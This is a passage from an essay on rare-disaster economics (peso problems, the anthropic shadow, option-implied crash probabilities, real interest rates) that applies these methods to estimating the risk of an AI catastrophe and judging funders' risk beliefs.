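This probably doesn't end the argument. Lu and Stachurski cite Emi Nakamura and colleagues, who estimated that the average disaster takes about six years to reach its lowest point and that the economy later recovers about half of the loss. Both findings make a one-year collapse look less realistic. But Nakamura's group also found that uncertainty about future growth rises sharply during a disaster, which has important effects on prices that a simple model of yearly losses leaves out. Lu and Stachurski also show that a rare disaster can have little effect on the price of a payment due soon and still dominate the price of a distant one. In their illustrative example, the disaster component of the price makes up about 95% of the value today of a fixed payment due in 25 years.

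Another of Ghosh and Julliard's tests applies to any peso problem. They assumed that rare disasters were the true explanation, worked out how likely bad years would have to be, and simulated 10,000 histories as long as the real one. Only about 2% of them produced a puzzle as large as the historical one. If bad years are common enough to explain the premium, 81 years of data will usually contain enough of them to make the puzzle disappear, so anyone who accepts the explanation also has to accept that the twentieth century was an unlikely sample.

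The 2% is strong evidence only if some other explanation makes the real history more likely. The test also can't account for an unprecedented disaster, because the artificial histories reuse years from the real one and so can't contain a year worse than the worst on record.

The disaster explanation solved one puzzle but made it harder to explain why returns differ between stocks. A national collapse hits nearly all stocks together, so giving more weight to bad years makes them look more alike in risk. For ten portfolios sorted by recent performance, the share of the differences in return that the model could explain fell from 79% to 0.1%.

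### Economic dark matter

The economist John Campbell has called rare disasters the "dark matter for economists". Astronomers infer dark matter from the motion of stars and galaxies because their theory of gravity can't explain that motion without it. Economists often infer the chance of a disaster from stock prices in the same way, because their model can't otherwise explain those prices. *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models* (Chen, Dou and Kogan, 2019) develops a measure of how much a model depends on this kind of inference.

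Chen and colleagues estimate the same quantities twice, first using only direct evidence, such as the history of consumption or dividends, and then adding prices and the model's equations, which link prices to those quantities. They compare the precision of the two estimates and look for the combination of quantities where the difference is greatest. If the second estimate is far more precise, most of the information comes from assuming that the model is right.

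One of their examples, a textbook formula for the price of a stock, shows how this can go wrong. If dividends grow at a rate g and investors discount the future at a rate r, the price should be (1 + g)/(r − g) times the current dividend. Suppose stocks sell for 34 times their dividends and the economist takes r to be 5%. The formula then gives growth of exactly 2%. Estimating growth from past dividends is much less precise. If growth varies by about 10 percentage points from year to year, a century of data leaves a standard error of one point. If r is really 6%, the same price implies growth of about 3%. The dividend data can't reliably distinguish 3% from 2%, so the economist has no good way to discover the error.

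Disaster probabilities are at least as hard to check. If the true rate is 1.7% a year, a century of one country's history gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell 1% from 3%. Chen and colleagues prove that as their measure grows without limit, even the best statistical test loses all power to detect that a model is wrong. A model that scores high on this measure also tends to fit past data well and new data badly. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this, because the weakness is in the model.

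Chen and colleagues also ask how the investors in these models, who supposedly know the chance of disaster, could have learned it if economists can't learn it from the historical record. The same question applies to anyone who claims to know the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe to within a percentage point or two.

Chen and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing versions of one model, because adding free parameters can lower a model's score without making the model more trustworthy. For models with a lot of dark matter, they suggest first estimating whatever the direct evidence can determine, then holding those values fixed while fitting the rest to prices. The resulting model fits the past less well but can predict better.

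### Samples that contain only survivors

A disaster can be missing from a sample by chance, as in a peso problem, or because of how the sample was chosen. Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross showed in 1995 how such selection can distort estimates of stock returns. Markets that collapse tend to drop out of the databases, so the markets economists study have higher average returns than an investor could have expected at the start.

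Imagine 100 national stock markets that each return 5% in a normal year and have a 1% chance every year of closing for good, with the loss of everything invested. The true average return is a little under 4%. After a century, about 37 markets remain. A historian who studies only those 37 finds an average return of 5% and no closures. To correct the estimate, the historian needs the records of the 63 markets that closed, because adding more survivors to the sample would give the same result.

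In a 1999 paper, Philippe Jorion and Goetzmann assembled share prices for 39 markets, including ones that war or revolution had interrupted. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the highest figure of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. These figures leave out dividends, so they don't measure the whole return. But they suggest that economists who took the United States as the normal case were generalizing from the best-performing market.

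### The anthropic shadow

Jorion and Goetzmann could look up the markets that failed, but human extinction would leave no one to look up the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this biases estimates of natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. People can only observe a past in which nothing killed everyone, so these dangers look less likely than they were. The "shadow" is the set of histories that would have left no observers.

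Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Half of possible histories have no eruption, and another 5% have an eruption that people survive. Someone alive at the end therefore has a 5 in 55 chance, or 9%, of having an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. For an event that nobody could survive, the ratio of the true chance to the one survivors see becomes infinite, and the paper concludes that "we should have no confidence" in estimates of such events from the historical record. If this is right, a disaster-free record gives modest evidence about the risk of other disasters but none about the risk of extinction.

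Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the calculation leaves out the important evidence that humanity survived at all. We can show this by extending the example above to a record of eleven million-year periods with one eruption, which people survived. We can then compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11.

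Given that people survived, a count as low as one eruption is 3.9 times as likely under the higher rate. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the chance of surviving all eleven periods is 39% under the lower rate and only 0.14% under the higher one, so survival is 281 times as likely under the lower rate. Together, survival and the low count are 72 times as likely under the lower rate. An ordinary count of eruptions gives the same ratio without correcting for the fact that the person counting had to be alive.

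Thomas illustrates the point with Jill, an observer on Mars who studies the Earth's volcanoes and would exist even if they had killed everyone on Earth. Jill can clearly treat the eruptions like a series of coin tosses. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same geological evidence. The only extra thing he knows is "I am Jack", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change an estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

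Thomas argues that Jack does not make the historian's mistake about stock markets. Thomas compares two ways of studying whether a Mediterranean diet prevents heart attacks. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow the diet learns almost nothing from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The historian, who studies only surviving markets, is like the first researcher. In Thomas's view, Jack's survival is something he discovered about the world and has to explain, so his evidence has the same force as Jill's.

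The argument assumes that people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to known chances, even when the event affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas admits that this will be controversial. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence instead apply that rule to an imaginary person who doesn't yet know who they are, and the two approaches can conflict. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) accepts the anthropic shadow and also argues that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue and that unexpectedly small human actions could set it off. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* agrees with Thomas and points out that a bias across all the histories with surviving observers doesn't make the record misleading for the observers in one of them. Thomas's case seems stronger, mainly because it uses all the evidence.

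For AI, the dispute makes a large difference only for people who feared extinction within a few years. The anthropic shadow doesn't apply to the many AI catastrophes that would leave plenty of people to record them. For extinction, even if Thomas is right, four years of survival should barely change the view of someone who gave even odds to no risk and a 1% yearly risk. Someone who gave even odds to no risk and a 40% yearly risk should, on Thomas's view, lower the probability of the 40% risk from 50% to 11%. Under the anthropic shadow, they could stay at 50% however many years passed.

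### What carries over to safety research

A funder of catastrophe-focused research can reasonably use the traders' defence. If the funder believed in late 2022 that the yearly chance of catastrophe was 2%, that belief implied a 92% chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2026, so calling it foolish because nothing had happened would be a peso problem. A funder who believed the yearly chance was 40% can still use the defence, but it is getting weaker, because that belief implied only a 13% chance of no catastrophe over the same period. If there has still been none by the end of 2030, the figure will be 1.7%, which is about as unlikely as the stock market's history was in Ghosh and Julliard's simulations.

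These calculations need a probability that the funder stated beforehand. The peso traders published something similar every month, since the forward price fixed the product of p and d, and they lost money when they were too gloomy. Grants come with no such number. Without one, a funder can decide after each quiet year that the danger was always rarer and larger, as a defender of the traders could. A funder who changes the estimate that way may be right, but has to give a reason other than the need to explain the quiet year.

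The defence also justifies less for a funder than for a trader. A forward contract protected its holder even if nobody understood the Mexican economy, but research, like the household's new wiring, protects people only if it works.

Barro's method is harder to transfer to AI. It relies on national economies resembling one another, GDP meaning much the same thing in each, and some countries having had disasters while others didn't. AI systems in different countries are not separate trials, because a global catastrophe that began in one would reach the others. The available pools are made up of cases such as past technologies, pandemics or industrial accidents, so we again have to decide what AI resembles. Even among economies, moving the threshold from 15% to 10% and treating slow disasters as sudden ones changed the results a great deal. Anyone who offers a pooled rate for AI should therefore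 say what counts as a case and show how much the rate changes under other reasonable choices. The pool should also include failures, because a list of only the technologies that people now regard as successes would repeat the historian's mistake.

The idea of dark matter suggests asking how much of any AI risk estimate comes from evidence that could have turned out otherwise. Suppose a researcher derives a 10% risk from an argument about how very capable systems would pursue their goals, and no observation of present systems could move the figure below 9% or above 11%. The argument may be sound, but the figure is no more reliable than the argument, and a funder shouldn't count the researcher's confidence as further evidence. As Mehra and Prescott did with interest rates, researchers can look for something else that ought to be true if the danger is real, and check it.

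Critics of the research have to meet the same standard, and they also fail it if they would reach the same verdict whatever happened. For example, a critic might call the money wasted after a quiet decade because there was no danger, but also call it wasted after a catastrophe because the research failed to prevent it.

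## How can option prices reveal the probability of a crash that has not happened?

Economists could not tell from the peso's forward price whether traders feared one rare collapse or frequent small falls. Option prices contain more information, because traders can choose how deep a fall to protect against. Traders buy and sell options every day, so economists have thousands of prices from years without a crash. *Disasters implied by equity index options* (Backus, Chernov and Martin, 2009) points out that these prices show how investors value extreme events "whether they happen in our sample or not".

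A *put option* is a contract that pays when an asset falls below a set price, called the exercise price. Suppose a stock index stands at 5,000 points, each worth a dollar, and a put with an exercise price of 4,000 expires in three months. If the index finishes at 3,500, the put pays $500. If it finishes above 4,000, the put pays nothing. Traders call this put "far out of the money" because the index would have to fall a long way before the put paid anything.

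The seller of the put usually keeps the buyer's money and pays nothing, but could owe hundreds or thousands of dollars after a crash. The seller therefore charges for the put even in calm years, just as an insurer charges homeowners whose houses never burn.

Puts with different exercise prices show what investors will pay for protection against falls of different sizes. Someone who buys the 4,000 put and sells a 3,900 put will receive $100 if the index finishes below 3,900 and nothing if it finishes above 4,000. The difference between the prices of the two puts is therefore roughly what investors will pay to receive $100 if the index falls by more than about 20%. A forward contract has only one price, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

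### The chance of a crash and the value of money in one

The price of a put depends on how likely it is to pay and on how much investors will want the money when it does. The *stochastic discount factor* is the weight investors give to a dollar received in each possible future. As in the disaster explanation of stock returns, this weight is high in hard times.

Backus and colleagues use a simple model in which consumption has a 1% chance each year of falling by about 26%. To match the average return on American stocks, the model needs a risk aversion (γ) of 6.59. An extra dollar is then worth 7.2 times as much in the disaster as in an ordinary year. Leaving interest aside, a promise of $1 in the disaster is worth 1% of $7.20, or $0.072, and a promise of $1 in all other cases is worth $0.99. The disaster accounts for 6.8% of the two promises' combined value.

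The *physical probability* of the disaster is its actual chance, 1%. The *risk-neutral probability* is 6.8%, the chance someone would infer from the prices if they assumed that investors value a dollar equally in good times and bad. It overstates the chance of the disaster because it also includes the extra value of money during a disaster. Prices alone aren't enough to separate the two, since a disaster with a 3.5% chance, in which a dollar was worth only twice as much as usual, would produce almost the same prices. To recover the physical probability, economists also need a theory of how much more people value money in a crash.

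### A formula for the price of a put

Barro and Liao (2020), in *Rare Disaster Probability and Options Pricing*, supply such a theory. They derive a formula for the price of a far-out-of-the-money put as a fraction of the index:

relative price = αz^α × pT × ε^(1+α−γ) / [(α−γ)(1+α−γ)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the physical probability of a disaster per year, and T is the time until the put expires, in years. For short periods, pT is roughly the chance of a disaster before then.
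- ε is the exercise price divided by the current index.
- γ is risk aversion, as before.
- z is the size of the smallest disaster, expressed as normal consumption divided by consumption in the disaster. A z of 1.1 means a fall of about 9%.
- α governs how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. The chance that a disaster exceeds a ratio x is (x/z)^−α. If α is 7 and z is 1.1, 41% of disasters are falls of more than 20%, and 1.5% are falls of more than half.

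If a disaster divides both consumption and the index by x, the put pays ε − 1/x of the original index, and each dollar of that payment has a weight of x^γ. The formula comes from multiplying the payment by its weight and by the chance of a disaster of that size, then adding up the results for every disaster large enough to make the put pay. It leaves out ordinary market movements and the possibility of two disasters in quick succession, so Barro and Liao use it only for puts with exercise prices at least 10% below the index and no more than six months to run. It also requires α to be larger than γ, because otherwise the most extreme disasters, though rare, would have so much weight that the price would be infinite.

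For the three-month put with an exercise price of 4,000, T is 0.25 and ε is 0.8. If α is 7, γ is 3.5, z is 1.1 and p is 6% a year, then αz^α is 13.64, pT is 0.015, ε^4.5 is 0.366 and the denominator is 3.5 × 4.5, or 15.75. The put therefore costs 0.48% of the index, or about $24.

Someone who ignored risk aversion would set γ to zero and infer from the $24 price that p is 47% a year, 7.8 times the true figure. With the same α and γ, the overestimate grows with the depth of the fall, from 5.1 times the true figure for a put struck 10% below the index to 40 times for one struck 50% below.

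On these numbers, the put pays out about once in 41 years, and then about $500 on average. If the index stayed near 5,000, an investor who bought a new put every quarter would spend about $3,900 over those 41 years to collect that $500. Barro and Liao note that the sellers, who may seem to be getting free money, have to pay out in the worst disasters, when money is most valuable. In this example, about 45% of the put's price comes from falls of more than half in the index, which happen roughly once in 1,100 years. A few decades of data are not enough to check whether falls that large are as rare as the formula assumes.

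Researchers had found that some option positions on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 3% a week. Martin (2007) later found in *Disasters and asset pricing* that heavy losses for option buyers are normal in a sample without a crash, even if crashes come only about once a century, so those losses could be another peso problem.

The inferred probability depends heavily on γ. If α stays at 7, the same $24 price implies very different physical probabilities:

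| Assumed risk aversion, γ | Implied chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 8.5% |
| 3.5 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% |

Comparing options with different exercise prices narrows this range. In the formula, the option price rises with ε at a rate that depends on α − γ, so economists can estimate that difference from option prices. If the difference is 3.5, raising γ from 2.5 to 4.5 also raises α from 6 to 8, and the implied probability falls only from 7.7% to 4.8%.

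Option prices don't determine γ. Barro and Liao assume it is about 3 to 4 because rare disasters would then explain the high average return on stocks. Ghosh and Julliard reject that explanation, so a sceptic who agrees with them has no reason to accept the 6% either.

### Twenty-four years of prices

Barro and Liao used a large dealer's price quotes for options on seven stock indices. For the S&P 500, the quotes ran from August 1994 to June 2018, with exercise prices from 50% to 90% of the index. They tested the formula's prediction that doubling the time to expiry should double the price of a far-out-of-the-money put. In the Black–Scholes model, where prices move in small steps and never jump, doubling the time raises the price of a put with an exercise price at the current index level by only about 41%. For the far-out-of-the-money puts on the S&P 500, price rose with time to the power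 of 0.99, close to the predicted 1. For puts at the current level, across all seven indices, the power was 0.50, as in Black–Scholes. Prices from market trading gave similar results for the far-out-of-the-money puts.

The probability of disaster clearly wasn't constant, so Barro and Liao estimated it separately for each month. They also added a term for the chance that this probability would suddenly rise. When investors become more afraid of a disaster, stock prices drop, and a put can pay even if the disaster never comes. For a put 10% below the index, this possibility alone can be worth as much as a 4% yearly chance of disaster. Leaving out the term would make the estimates of the probability of disaster too high.

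With this correction, the estimated chance of disaster for the United States averaged 6.2% a year. It reached 29% in August 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was failing, and peaked at 42% in late 2008, after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In early 2017 it was about 1%. These are yearly rates at particular moments, and the high ones usually fell quickly. The estimates for the seven indices rose and fell together, which suggests that investors mostly feared one global disaster.

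Barro and Liao calculate that, if their estimates are right, the United States had a 22% chance of getting through the whole period without a disaster, which they define as a fall in output or consumption of roughly 10% or more. The recession after 2008 was too small to count. The three years from 2008 to 2010 contributed about 30% of the total risk, measured as the sum of the yearly hazards.

The disaster-free record is mild evidence that the option-based estimates were too high. The chance of no disaster was 22% if Barro and Liao were right, and 43% if the true risk was 3.5% a year, which is within the 3–4% range suggested by the pooled history of many countries. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower risk is therefore about 2. Few economists think there is no risk at all, but a disaster-free record would then have been certain, and the ratio would rise to about 4.5. Someone who began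 with even odds between no risk and Barro and Liao's estimates should have ended with an 18% chance that Barro and Liao were right. The other six indices add less evidence than they seem to, because a global disaster would probably have hit all seven together.

Some of the swings in the estimates may reflect changes in how investors felt about risk. Barro and Liao hold γ and α constant and attribute the monthly changes to p, although they acknowledge that γ or α could have changed instead. In the worked example, raising γ from 3.5 to 5.5 would increase the put's price as much as raising p from 6% to 39%. Their estimates of the exponent on ε hint that γ or α did change around 2008. The exponent was 6.3 in the five years before March 2008 and 4.0 in the five years after. Since it equals 1 + α − γ, either investors had become more averse to risk or they had begun to fear larger disasters. The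 true chance of disaster in late 2008 may well have been lower than 42%.

The estimates do contain some information about the economy. When the estimated probability rose by one percentage point, the worst tenth of outcomes for economic growth over the following year got worse by about 0.2 points, while average growth didn't reliably change. A measure of disaster risk should show this pattern, but the pattern can't confirm that the average probability was 6% rather than 3%.

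### Do options agree with economic history?

Backus and colleagues reached a different conclusion about large disasters. They took a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to S&P 500 options from 1987 to 2003 and removed the effect of risk aversion to find the pattern of falls in consumption that investors seemed to expect. They then compared it with a pattern based on the international history of disasters.

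The 2011 version from Backus and colleagues reports the annual probability of a large fall in consumption, estimated from option prices and from historical data. For growth at least three standard deviations below average, a drop in consumption of about 8%, the two estimates were almost the same, at 0.0086 from options and 0.0090 from historical data. For growth at least five standard deviations below average, a drop of about 14%, they were 0.0002 and 0.0079, or about once in 5,000 years and once in 127 years. Option prices implied more than one small shock a year instead of rare collapses.

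If this is right, investors were much less afraid of an economic collapse than Barro's explanation of stock returns requires. But Backus and colleagues assumed that the chance of a disaster never changed. Seo and Wachter (2016) argue in *Option prices in a model with stochastic disaster risk* that this assumption caused the disagreement.

Their argument uses *implied volatility*, the size of the yearly fluctuations in the index that would justify an option's price in the Black–Scholes model. From 1996 to 2012, the implied volatility of three-month puts on the S&P 500 averaged 21% when the exercise price equaled the current index level and 24% when it was 6% lower. A model with a constant chance of large disasters gives 11% and 20%. Backus and colleagues saw that the model's figures rose too steeply as the exercise price fell, and concluded that its disasters were too large.

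Seo and Wachter point out that the bigger error is at the current index level, where the model gives about half the observed implied volatility. Stock prices in the model hardly move in ordinary years because only dividends change. If the chance of disaster varies, prices also move whenever investors become more or less afraid. When Seo and Wachter let the chance vary, keeping its average at about 3.6% a year and the disasters as large as before, implied volatility at the current index level rose to about 20%, close to the observed figure. They had taken the model's settings from earlier work on stock returns, without using option prices, so the option prices were an independent test of the model.

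Seo and Wachter also checked the rival theory against consumption data. If small shocks were as common as Backus and colleagues inferred, many should have struck the United States after the Second World War. Seo and Wachter calculate that the chance of seventy years of consumption as steady as the actual record would then have been less than one in a million. This is strong evidence against such frequent small shocks, though some other pattern of moderate shocks might still fit both the options and the consumption data.

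In another test, Seo and Wachter addressed the "dark matter" objection that disaster models depend on things nobody can observe. They replaced their distribution of disaster sizes with a very different one, which had fewer small disasters and fewer extreme ones, and the option prices barely changed. The model's success therefore doesn't depend on having picked the right distribution, but we also can't use these options to determine which distribution is right. All the options had exercise prices no more than 6% below the index. Barro and Liao's puts, at 10% to 50% below, should contain more information about extreme falls, but investors trade the ones furthest below the index so rarely that the dealer had to work out many of the prices from those of other contracts.

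Option prices are therefore compatible with rare, large disasters, and Seo and Wachter give the more convincing explanation of why they had seemed incompatible. The prices still leave the average yearly chance of a disaster uncertain by a factor of about two, even among economists who accept the disaster explanation.

### Large losses or scarce money

The *carry trade* is another example of how much the value of money in a crisis matters. An investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. The trade makes money on average, and a natural explanation is a peso problem, in which the high-interest currency occasionally collapses and wipes out years of profits. *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) tested this explanation by studying investors who also bought currency options to protect themselves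 from a collapse.

The options limit how much such an investor can lose. If the hedged trade still makes money in ordinary times, huge losses can't explain the profit. If the trade earns 2% in a normal year and loses 5% in a bad one, and one year in fifty is bad, the average return is almost 1.9% a year. For investors to regard this as no better than breaking even, a dollar in the bad year would have to be worth about 20 times as much to them as a dollar in a normal year. In the published version of their paper, Burnside and colleagues conclude that the profits do reflect a peso problem, but that the rare event is distinguished by a high stochastic discount factor (the value investors place on a dollar in that event) rather than by very large losses.

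A high price for protection can therefore mean that investors expect frequent crashes, deep crashes, or money to be very scarce when a crash comes. The effect of scarce money may be larger than Barro and Liao's formula allows. In their 2009 draft, Backus and colleagues estimated that the risk aversion implied by option prices was 14 when stocks fell by 10% and 3.5 when they rose by 10%. An economist who assumes that risk aversion is always near 3.5 will mistake some of the extra weight investors place on bad outcomes for a higher chance of disaster.

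### Prices before the first crash

All these methods assume that investors knew roughly how likely a crash was. The history of the options market gives reason to doubt it. On a single day in October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by 20.5%. Barro and Liao extended their American estimates back to 1983 and found that the probability of disaster implied by options changed dramatically:

| Period | Average implied chance of disaster per year |
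|---|---|
| June 1983 – September 1987 | 0.4% |
| October 1987 – September 1988 | 28.3% |
| October 1988 – July 1994 | 2.9% |
| August 1994 – June 2018 | 7.0% |

The estimate peaked at a rate of 135% a year, which implies about an 11% chance of disaster within a month. (Barro and Liao give 89% in a footnote, but that is the chance of no disaster in that month.) The panic soon passed, but the estimates never settled back to their earlier average. According to Martin, the crash is also when investors began paying more than Black–Scholes prices for puts with strike prices far below the index.

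The data from before 1994 are poor. They cover a different index, the S&P 100, with many months missing and few puts with strike prices more than about 10% below the index. Still, measurement error can't easily explain a sevenfold increase between the calm periods before and after the crash. It is also unlikely that a one-day stock market crash made the American economy seven times as prone to disaster. Seo and Wachter mention that traders before 1987 may simply have used the Black–Scholes formula, which ignores sudden crashes. If so, the 0.4% mostly reflected the formula rather than investors' considered opinion.

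Investors may instead have overreacted after the crash, and the absence of a disaster since then slightly supports that idea. But if they were too complacent before the crash, they could hardly have learned this from the absence of disasters. The chance of no disaster between June 1983 and September 1987 was 98% if the rate was 0.4% a year and 88% if it was 2.9%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

Option prices can also understate a danger that investors have seen before. *The Missing Tail Risk in Option Prices* (Brown, Çakır Melek and colleagues, 2023) compared oil prices from 2001 to 2022 with the range of outcomes that options had implied in advance. Actual prices landed in the lowest 1% of that range significantly more often than the options had implied. This is surprising because a risk-neutral probability should exaggerate the chance of outcomes that hurt investors.

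The options might have been cheap because airlines and others who benefit from low oil prices had no need for them. Brown and colleagues think instead that investors underestimated the risk, since oil producers have good reason to insure against low prices. They had more than 3,700 one-month forecasts, but the collapses they name belong to only three episodes, in 2008, 2014–15 and 2020, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of forecasts.

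Option prices in September 1987 implied that an economic disaster happened about once every 250 years. A few years later, they implied one every 35 years. Traders in 1987 could at least learn from the crash of 1929, but no trader today has seen an AI catastrophe, so a low price for protection against one would be weak evidence that the danger is small.

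## What do market prices and insurance terms say about an AI catastrophe?

Nobody trades a financial contract that pays out if humanity dies out, so economists who want to know what investors expect from AI look at assets that people trade for other reasons. The prices of these assets should change if investors thought AI might transform the world or end it. Most of this work uses long-term government bonds, because a Treasury bond pays the same whichever AI company succeeds.

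### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from the premise that people save to consume more later. If they expect AI to kill everyone in twenty years, they have no reason to save for the years after that. If they expect AI to make them far richer, they have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them when they are rich. In both cases people lend less and borrow more, so the *real interest rate* (the rate after inflation) has to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

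The standard formula for a safe real interest rate r is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here ρ is impatience, or how much more people want a dollar now than a dollar next year, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ is risk aversion, as before. Lenders want compensation for the chance that they won't be alive to collect (δ) and for the dollar mattering less to them if they survive and consume more (γg).

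If ρ is 1%, γ is 2, g is 1% and nobody fears extinction, the real rate is 3%. It rises to 5% if people come to fear a 2% yearly chance of extinction, or if they come to expect growth of 2% instead of 1%. An observer who sees only the rate can't tell which of these people expect. Chow and colleagues define the prosperous scenario as growth above 30% a year. With the same ρ and γ, growth of 30% would push the one-year rate to about 70%.

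Extinction is simpler than a stock market crash in one respect, because its effect on prices doesn't depend on γ. After extinction a dollar is worth nothing, so a 20% chance of extinction before a bond matures simply takes 20% off the bond's price. The yield, which is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond and holds it to the end, rises as follows:

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year yield (percentage points) | Rise in a 30-year yield (percentage points) |
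|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

A one-in-five chance that everyone dies within thirty years would therefore raise the 30-year yield by only 0.7 percentage points, and yields often move that much for other reasons.

The growth half of the argument is easier to test, and economists disagree about the results. Chow and colleagues found that high real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link in 89 countries, using professional inflation forecasts to calculate real rates. In 2026, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers argued that high real rates reflected rapid growth to come. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) responded with a chart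 from a 2016 study that casts doubt on the link.

Chow and colleagues reasonably reply to such studies that long-term bonds are better evidence, because high interest rates slow growth over a few years, and this can hide the long-run effect. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so each country's record contains just one or two separate 20-year periods. Also, no country in the sample grew at anything close to 30% a year.

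### Why extinction has no price of its own

An insurance policy against extinction would be worthless, because nobody would be left to claim on it. In option-pricing terms, the stochastic discount factor after extinction is zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that the factor could also be zero in a world so rich that everyone can consume as much as they like.

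Almost no comparison of asset prices can reveal the risk of extinction, because the risk lowers the prices being compared by the same proportion. Suppose a bond that pays $1 in 2056 would sell for 40 cents if extinction were impossible, and a put option expiring on the same day would sell for 4 cents. If investors decide there is a 20% chance of extinction before then, the bond falls to 32 cents and the put to 3.2 cents, so the put still costs a tenth as much as the bond. Economists who compare options with different exercise prices therefore learn only how likely a crash is if humanity survives. Fear of extinction does affect what people will pay today for anything in the future, so Chow and colleagues look at the level of interest rates.

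Investors also have little incentive to correct a market that underestimates the risk. Someone who is sure that others are too complacent can borrow for thirty years and spend the money now, but they still have to repay it if they are wrong. They can profit only if other investors become frightened before the catastrophe, because nobody would benefit from having predicted an extinction that came without warning. If that fear raised the real yield on a bond with a single payment in thirty years from 3% to 4%, the bond's price would fall by 25%, and anyone who had bet against it would gain.

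Unlike extinction, a catastrophe that leaves survivors is one where insurance and put options can pay out when people badly need the money. But fear of such a disaster pushes interest rates down, as Mehra and Prescott pointed out. With γ at 2, a 1% yearly chance of a 40% fall in consumption lowers the safe real rate by about 1.8 points, if the government would still pay its debts. A 1.8% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate by about the same amount, so if investors came to fear both at once, rates might not move.

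Chow and colleagues revised their paper in June 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the new version keeps the main argument but also shows that uncertainty about future consumption can make people save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates.

### Real interest rates in 2026

*10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports that the ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bond had a real yield of 2.95% on 3 December 2026. Yields had risen sharply during the year. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that an August auction of 30-year bonds had the highest real yield in nearly 25 years, half a percentage point above February's. Investors would have caused a rise of the same size if they had gone from seeing no chance of extinction before the 30-year bond matured to seeing a 14% chance.

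Higher interest rates have plenty of ordinary explanations, though. Tipswatch attributes them to the inflation that followed the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by companies and the government. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in the whole of 2025. AI may therefore be raising interest rates simply because data centres are expensive. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, attributes most of the rise to the American budget deficit instead. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also casts doubt on the data-centre explanation, because it reports that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, as a decline in house-building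 has offset the new data centres.

Estimates of the natural real rate, the short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen more slowly, by about one percentage point since 2020. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tracked how markets reacted to particular pieces of news and found that neither AI news nor news about government borrowing explained the rise. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not yet showing up in interest rates.

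Real interest rates put a rough ceiling on the yearly chance of extinction that investors expect. If impatience and growth contributed nothing to a 3% real yield, all of it could reflect a 3% yearly chance of extinction. Both normally contribute something, so investors probably expect a lower chance than that, unless fear of a survivable catastrophe is holding rates down. This ceiling is much lower than the upper limit of 75% a year based on four disaster-free years, but it only limits what investors believe, and they may be wrong. It is also a loose ceiling, since a 3% yearly chance of extinction compounds to 60% over thirty years.

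### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at how bond yields changed around AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction, and a new model makes either outcome seem closer, yields should rise.

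On average, bond yields at some maturities fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the release of a new AI model, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release. Outside testers had early access to some of the models, so news may have leaked.

Thirty events is a small sample, and bond yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI. To see how easily chance could produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones. Chance alone would produce a result as extreme about 4% of the time (p = 0.039) for the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, allowing for the many bonds they tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, which is not strong evidence. A different test, which kept the release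 dates but shifted the bond data, gave 8% for the shorter period and 15% for the longer one.

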